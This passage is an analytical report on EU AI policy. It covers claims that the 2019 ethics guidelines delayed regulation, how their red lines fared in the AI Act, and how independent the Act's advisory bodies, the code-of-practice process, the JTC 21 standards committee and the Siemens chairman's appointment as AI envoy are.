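The best evidence for delay is the group's timetable. Its second task was to recommend policy, including any new laws. In November 2018 it broke off that discussion because it feared missing the deadline for the ethics guidelines, and Klöver and Fanta reported that the work was still on hold when the guidelines appeared. DIGITALEUROPE, which saw little need for stricter laws, benefited from the pause. But the tight schedule could also explain the pause, since the Commission had given 52 people nine months to finish the guidelines and wanted the second report soon afterwards.

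Smuha defended the process but also supplied more evidence for the critics. Organisations tried out the checklist from June to December 2019, and Smuha praised the EU for setting up this trial "rather than rushing into a regulatory process". That treats the trial as a reason to delay regulation, even if a respectable one. Smuha also pointed out that the Commission had never suspended work on new rules, and that its incoming president, Ursula von der Leyen, had promised to propose AI legislation within 100 days of taking office.

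The group's June 2019 recommendations are hard to reconcile with a plan to avoid binding law. The group called on the EU to explore binding rules for the "critical concerns". For AI that could significantly affect people's lives, it also asked the EU to consider compulsory traceability, audits and checks before use. Pachl thought the part on regulation "rather watered-down", but the group, companies included, had raised the possibility of binding law less than three months after publishing the guidelines.

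Von der Leyen's Commission did not keep the 100-day promise. In February 2020 it published a White Paper, which set out policy options for discussion. It proposed the AI Act only in April 2021, two years after the guidelines. Nobody has shown that a law would have come sooner without the guidelines, and they may have made it easier to write, because the proposal used five of their seven requirements.

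EUobserver found the Commission's explanation for leaving out the other two requirements in a footnote, which described environmental and social well-being as "too vague for a legal act". But the guidelines count these as a single requirement, and EUobserver did not name the second missing one.

*The Ethical Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, Ramak Molavi Vasse'i's (2019) reply to Smuha in the same law journal, complained of a different delay, calling the guidelines a "procrastination of effective law enforcement". The AI Act does not settle that complaint, which would hold if authorities had neglected existing laws while everyone discussed ethics.

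### The ethicists' complaint of 2020

The White Paper angered Metzinger for almost the opposite reason. In *Und was ist mit der Ethik?*, he and Mark Coeckelbergh, another philosopher in the group, protested that the Commission had now purged ethics from its policy. They complained that the White Paper ignored autonomous weapons and that the Commission had not waited for the group's final results. Members had learned of the White Paper from the press. Metzinger and Coeckelbergh concluded that the few ethicists in the group had been "nothing but a fig leaf".

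They most liked a plan for compulsory checks on AI systems before sale, but objected to limiting it to "high-risk" sectors because software moves easily from one sector to another. They also welcomed the link to climate policy and the mention of risks to mental health.

In 2019 Metzinger warned that ethics would take the place of law. Less than a year later the Commission was planning law and, in his view, had dropped the ethics. He could consistently want both, but the White Paper is poor evidence that the Commission was using ethics to delay or avoid legislation. It fits better with the charge that the ethics was a fig leaf, and that the Commission welcomed the ethicists' prestige but then gave them little attention.

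Metzinger had his own interest in criticising that neglect, since he represented universities and much of what he wanted would have gone to them. He and Coeckelbergh criticised the Commission for ignoring the group's proposal for 720 professorships in AI ethics, and in his 2019 slides he had asked for 12.5% of the investment to fund a European ethics hub and a network across universities. This doesn't make him wrong about industry, but members other than companies also asked for things that would benefit their own side.

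### The red lines in the AI Act

If industry removed the red lines from the guidelines to keep them out of law, it only partly succeeded. The table compares the December 2018 draft with the AI Act as adopted in 2024.

| Proposed red line | Draft guidelines, December 2018 | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen scoring | Large-scale moral scoring by public authorities endangers freedom and autonomy | Article 5 bans social scoring that leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated context |
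| Facial recognition | Automatic identification raises "strong concerns" unless the law or core values clearly justify it | Article 5 bans live biometric identification by police in public places, with exceptions such as searches for missing people and for suspects in serious crimes |
| AI in disguise | People must know, or be able to check, that they are dealing with a machine | Article 50 requires providers to make sure people know, unless it is obvious; there is an exception for some systems used against crime |
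| Autonomous weapons | The group supports the European Parliament's call for a common, legally binding position | Article 2 excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes |

The Act is stricter than the draft on citizen scoring, because its ban also covers private companies. The rule on disguised AI does much of what the red line was meant to do, though it does so through a duty to inform people. Metzinger and Bergmann's idea was weakened most on facial recognition as it passed into civilian law. Police can still identify people from recorded footage, subject to the Act's rules for high-risk systems, and the exceptions for live use leave room for argument. An analysis on the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2024) argued that decisions late in the negotiations had "squandered" some of the protection the Act could have offered.

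The 2021 proposal did not cover autonomous weapons. Metzinger complained in Forschung & Lehre that it had dealt with them in one sentence, and he blamed the arms lobby. He offered no evidence for this, and another explanation is that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. But the treaties do not prevent the EU from backing an international ban, and the European Parliament had voted by 566 to 47 in 2018 for negotiations on one.

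## Who advises the Commission on AI now, and how independent they are

The AI Act created two advisory groups, which started work in June 2026. It separates independent experts from company representatives, who had sat together on the High-Level Group. The Scientific Panel has 60 experts, who must be independent of AI companies, and the Advisory Forum has 174 members from business, civil society and academia. Companies can also influence how the Act is applied through a code of practice, technical standards and direct advice to the Commission's president. Campaigners have attacked all three.

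### The Scientific Panel

The panel advises national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose AI models. The Commission lists the panel's main tasks as warning the AI Office about systemic risks, advising on how to classify and evaluate these models, and supporting the authorities that check AI products on the market.

Panel members sit in a personal capacity for two-year terms, which the Commission can renew. They may not work for a provider of general-purpose models or have a contract with one. The Commission has published their declarations of interest, which it refused to do for the High-Level Group. Most members work at universities, and the rest work for research organisations, civil society groups or bodies linked to the public sector. No country has more than three nationals on the panel, and 47 of the 60 members are EU citizens.

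The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI policy researcher from Cambridge, as chair and Nicolas Moës, who has led the think tank The Future Society, as vice-chair. Other members include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the law professor Michèle Finck, and Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. The French roboticist Raja Chatila and the Swedish computer scientist Fredrik Heintz are the only members who also served on the High-Level Group.

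These rules are much stricter than those of the High-Level Group, whose chair held an "independent" seat while sitting on SAP's supervisory board. Article 68 of the Act requires panel members to be independent of any provider of AI systems, so he almost certainly would not have qualified for the panel.

The ban on jobs and contracts covers only current ties, so it does not exclude members such as Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, who used to work at OpenAI. Excluding all former employees would be a mistake, since few people outside AI companies know how they build and test their models. It is less clear how the ban applies to a company grant to a member's university, which was the main complaint about the High-Level Group's academics. The public can at least check the published declarations.

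Independence from companies also doesn't guarantee a range of opinions. The Commission names mostly technical fields, such as capability evaluation, cyber offence and the measurement of computing power. These suit the panel's task, but someone who knows how AI affects warehouse workers or welfare claimants would have little chance of a seat.

On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which people had lost control of AI models, whether people can still monitor models, and self-improving AI. Seven years earlier, the High-Level Group had reduced its passage on self-improving AI to a footnote.

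### The Advisory Forum

Companies have seats on the Forum. Article 67 of the Act requires a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests and, among the commercial members, between small firms and larger ones. This duty is firmer than the one in the Commission's general rules, which require balance only "as far as possible". But the Act does not define balance either, so people can still argue about whether the numbers are balanced.

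The European Commission chose the 174 members from more than 700 applicants. Five bodies have permanent seats: the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, its cybersecurity agency ENISA, and the standards organisations CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. In its summary of the membership, the Commission mentions civil society, academia and industry but doesn't say how many members come from each.

In *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026), the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) counted 36 Forum members that are registered as non-profit organisations, or 21% of the seats. ECNL, which itself has a member on the Forum, complained that "only a fifth" of the seats had gone to groups that promote rights and the public interest.

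That figure is a rough guide at best, because trade associations are often non-profit in law and some of the 36 may speak for business. The other 138 seats, or 79%, include academics as well as companies. Unless at least 51 of those seats belong to universities and other non-commercial members, business holds more than half of the Forum, which then fails ALTER-EU's majority test. Even so, 21% would be well above the 12% that civil society had on the High-Level Group by the Commission's own count.

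ECNL's complaint about the delay is stronger. The Commission took nine months after applications closed to choose the members, and the Forum first met on 19 June 2026. In April, ECNL had brought together more than 35 civil society organisations and researchers to urge the AI Office to hurry. The Forum therefore missed the first half of the year, when the Commission was working on guidelines for high-risk AI systems and the EU was negotiating the AI Omnibus, a package of changes to the Act. The delay probably hurt civil society more than business. Large companies already have lobbyists in Brussels, while ECNL describes the Forum as the only formal body that guarantees civil society a role in advising on the Act.

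At its second meeting, on 16 November, the Forum elected one co-chair for its non-commercial members and one for its commercial members, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, represents the non-commercial members. Catarina Nunes Santos of Starkdata, a Portuguese company that sells predictive analytics, represents the commercial members. The two sides therefore share the leadership equally, regardless of how many members each has, and the commercial co-chair does not come from a technology giant.

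The Forum has limited control over its own agenda. It gives opinions at the request of the Commission or the AI Board, which represents the member states. In November the AI Office presented the topics it wanted advice on, and members split into groups to discuss either AI companions or AI agents. ECNL had asked in July whether the Commission would treat the Forum as a "box-ticking" exercise, but two meetings are too few to tell.

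### The code of practice

Before either group existed, the Commission organised the writing of the code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies can follow this voluntary code to show that they meet the Act's rules for their models. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs drafted it between September 2024 and July 2025, with comments from nearly 1,000 participants.

Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl examined the process in *Coded for privileged access* (April 2025), using interviews with insiders and lobbying papers. They found that model providers, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had dedicated workshops with the chairs, while most other participants had far less chance to interact with the chairs. They argued that this access helped companies weaken the text. In the third draft, for example, large-scale discrimination moved from the list of risks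 every provider had to assess to an optional list.

The Commission announced the workshops at the start, explaining that the code was addressed mainly to providers, and promised to share the minutes with all participants. The Act supports this approach, since Article 56 lets the AI Office invite providers to help draw up codes and gives civil society, academics and other experts a supporting role.

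The companies therefore did have privileged access, but its effect on the text is harder to establish, because a draft can change after a meeting with companies for reasons other than what they said there. The companies also did not get everything they wanted, since Meta refused to sign the final code and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The signatories still have their own channel to the Commission, which has held at least four meetings of a "Signatory Taskforce".

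The rules on balanced membership offered critics little help because they govern who becomes a member of an expert group, and the code had no such membership. Almost anyone with a relevant interest could register as a participant, and the chairs then met some participants separately. Officials could truthfully describe the process as open to all, even though some participants had much better access than others.

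### The committee that writes the standards

The dispute over technical standards matters more for high-risk AI, such as systems that help select job applicants or diagnose patients. The Act sets general requirements for these systems, for example that people must be able to oversee them. Standards will specify what a company has to do. Once the Commission approves a standard and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that any company following it complies with the requirements it covers.

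The Commission asked two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, has existed since June 2021. In *Bias baked in* (January 2025), Corporate Europe Observatory looked at 143 of its members and found that 55% represented companies or consultancies. Another 23 (16%) came from academia and 13 (9%) from civil society.

In its answer to the Ombudsman, the European Commission cited a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group sent out in March 2025. According to the results, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts.

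Both counts could be accurate, even though they appear to contradict each other. Corporate Europe Observatory grouped consultants with the companies, while a self-employed consultant who filled in the questionnaire could easily have ticked "independent". To tell which label fits, one would have to know who pays the consultants. Corporate Europe Observatory has asked for that information, but the Commission could not supply it. The Commission conceded that it had no official statistics, and that the committee's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert.

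Corporate Europe Observatory also objected that there were no public minutes or lists of participants. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) called transparency "a key principle" and pointed to the CEN-CENELEC code of conduct. The code was odd evidence to choose, because it tells participants not to reveal who said something, or who that person works for, unless the information is in the official minutes or the person has consented. Many organisations have such a rule so that people can speak freely, but it does not help outsiders find out who is writing the standards.

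The Commission had a better case on the substance. It argued that writing technical specifications takes industry expertise, and that companies' role is naturally "central" because they will be the main users of the standards. It also scrutinised the work rather than simply approving whatever companies preferred. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as non-voting observers, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their scope and level of detail. The Commission also refused to accept ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard on AI management, as sufficient for the Act's rules on quality management, because its concept of "risk" differs from the Act's.

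Civil society is also represented on the committee. The trade union confederation ETUC leads its task group on inclusiveness, and the consumer group ANEC has experts in every working group. The EU helps pay for this work through grants that cover standards of all kinds, averaging €1.37 million a year for ANEC and €366,000 for ETUC. But the Commission acknowledged that such organisations still struggle with the cost and length of standards work. A company with a product to sell can more easily justify paying an engineer to attend meetings for several years.

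### The Ombudsman's decision of November 2026

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to hold JTC 21 to rules like those for expert groups, requiring published affiliations, public minutes and a balanced membership. Teresa Anjinho, who had succeeded Emily O'Reilly as Ombudsman, opened an inquiry that September.

In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the public has an overriding interest in seeing approved standards, because they form part of EU law. The Commission argued that the ruling does not cover drafts or minutes, because a draft has no legal effect until it is cited in the Official Journal. It added that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards.

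In an April 2026 letter, published as the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), Anjinho noted that the court had not decided whether the public interest might also extend to minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting to find out what legal means the Commission could use to demand more openness.

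In her decision of 25 November 2026, Anjinho found no maladministration. According to the summary in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account, had subjected their work to "meaningful substantive review" and was trying to involve more of civil society. Anjinho also made several suggestions and encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies to be more open. Her office announced the result under the headline *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), which is more favourable to the critics than the formal finding.

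The decision clears the Commission's supervision of the process but does not establish that JTC 21 is balanced. Anjinho has no power over CEN and CENELEC, because the Ombudsman investigates only EU institutions. The committee also falls outside the expert-group rules, because the Commission requested the standards but did not create the committee that writes them.

### The envoy from Siemens

In early June 2026 the Commission appointed Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Danish chairman of Siemens, as its special envoy for industrial AI. He advises President Ursula von der Leyen and Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, and is to write a report with recommendations. His remit covers data centres, chips, cloud computing, language models and the use of AI in industry, according to the European Commission's *Commission appoints Jim Hagemann Snabe as Special Envoy for Industrial Artificial Intelligence*.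 He serves without pay until 31 March 2027.

Euronews' *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions* (2026) reported that 41 centre-left members of the European Parliament questioned the choice, partly because Siemens is a major company from von der Leyen's home country. On 10 June, Transparency International EU, Corporate Europe Observatory, LobbyControl and The Good Lobby asked the Commission to revoke the appointment. Besides Siemens, they objected to Snabe's seats on the boards of Bloom Energy, which supplies on-site power to data centres, and Temasek, an investment fund with holdings across the digital industry. In Engelbrecht-Bogdanov's *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment* (2026), Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory also alleged that Snabe owns AI shares worth millions of euros.

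The Commission answered that it had made a "thorough assessment" before the appointment and found no conflict of interest. It praised experience that its own staff could not match. Snabe agreed to suspend his roles on Google Cloud's advisory board and the board of the software company C3.ai while he serves. Agence Europe's *European Commission says it has put “robust safeguards” in place* (2026) reported that safeguards also cover the period after he leaves, when he could return to industry. The Commission's announcement did not list the Siemens chairmanship among the roles he would suspend.

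The Commission can reasonably ask an industrialist how factories could make better use of AI, but its distinction between Snabe's posts is harder to defend. If advising Google Cloud was too close to his work as envoy, chairing Siemens should have been as well, because Siemens sells AI for industry, the subject of his report. Likewise, a recommendation to build more data centres could bring business to Bloom Energy. None of this shows that Snabe will favour these companies, but conflict-of-interest rules are usually meant to avoid relying on an adviser's good character.

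The four groups had received no reply by 10 September, when the Ombudsman opened an inquiry. MLex's *Unanswered query over EU industrial AI envoy's impartiality draws in ombudsman* (2026) described the inquiry as a request that the Commission remedy its failure to answer their letter, a narrower matter than whether the appointment was proper. On 12 November the Ombudsman published a case page on the appointment itself, *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations* (2026), which covers the alleged conflict of interest and the Commission's rules on special advisers.

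Those rules do not mention balance, since one person cannot represent a mix of interests. The European Commission's *Special advisers* explains that each adviser must sign a declaration that the role does not conflict with their other activities. Advisers work about 25 days a year on average. An earlier decision by the European Ombudsman set out that the Commission must also check their outside work under the EU's staff rules. But the Commission does not have to look for a second adviser with the perspective of workers or consumers, as it would when filling seats on an expert group.

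The check on conflicts of interest is therefore the only safeguard, and the Commission applied it less strictly to Snabe than the AI Act does to the Scientific Panel. Snabe chairs a company that sells AI systems, so he could not plausibly meet the panel's independence requirement, but as envoy he advises the Commission's president directly.
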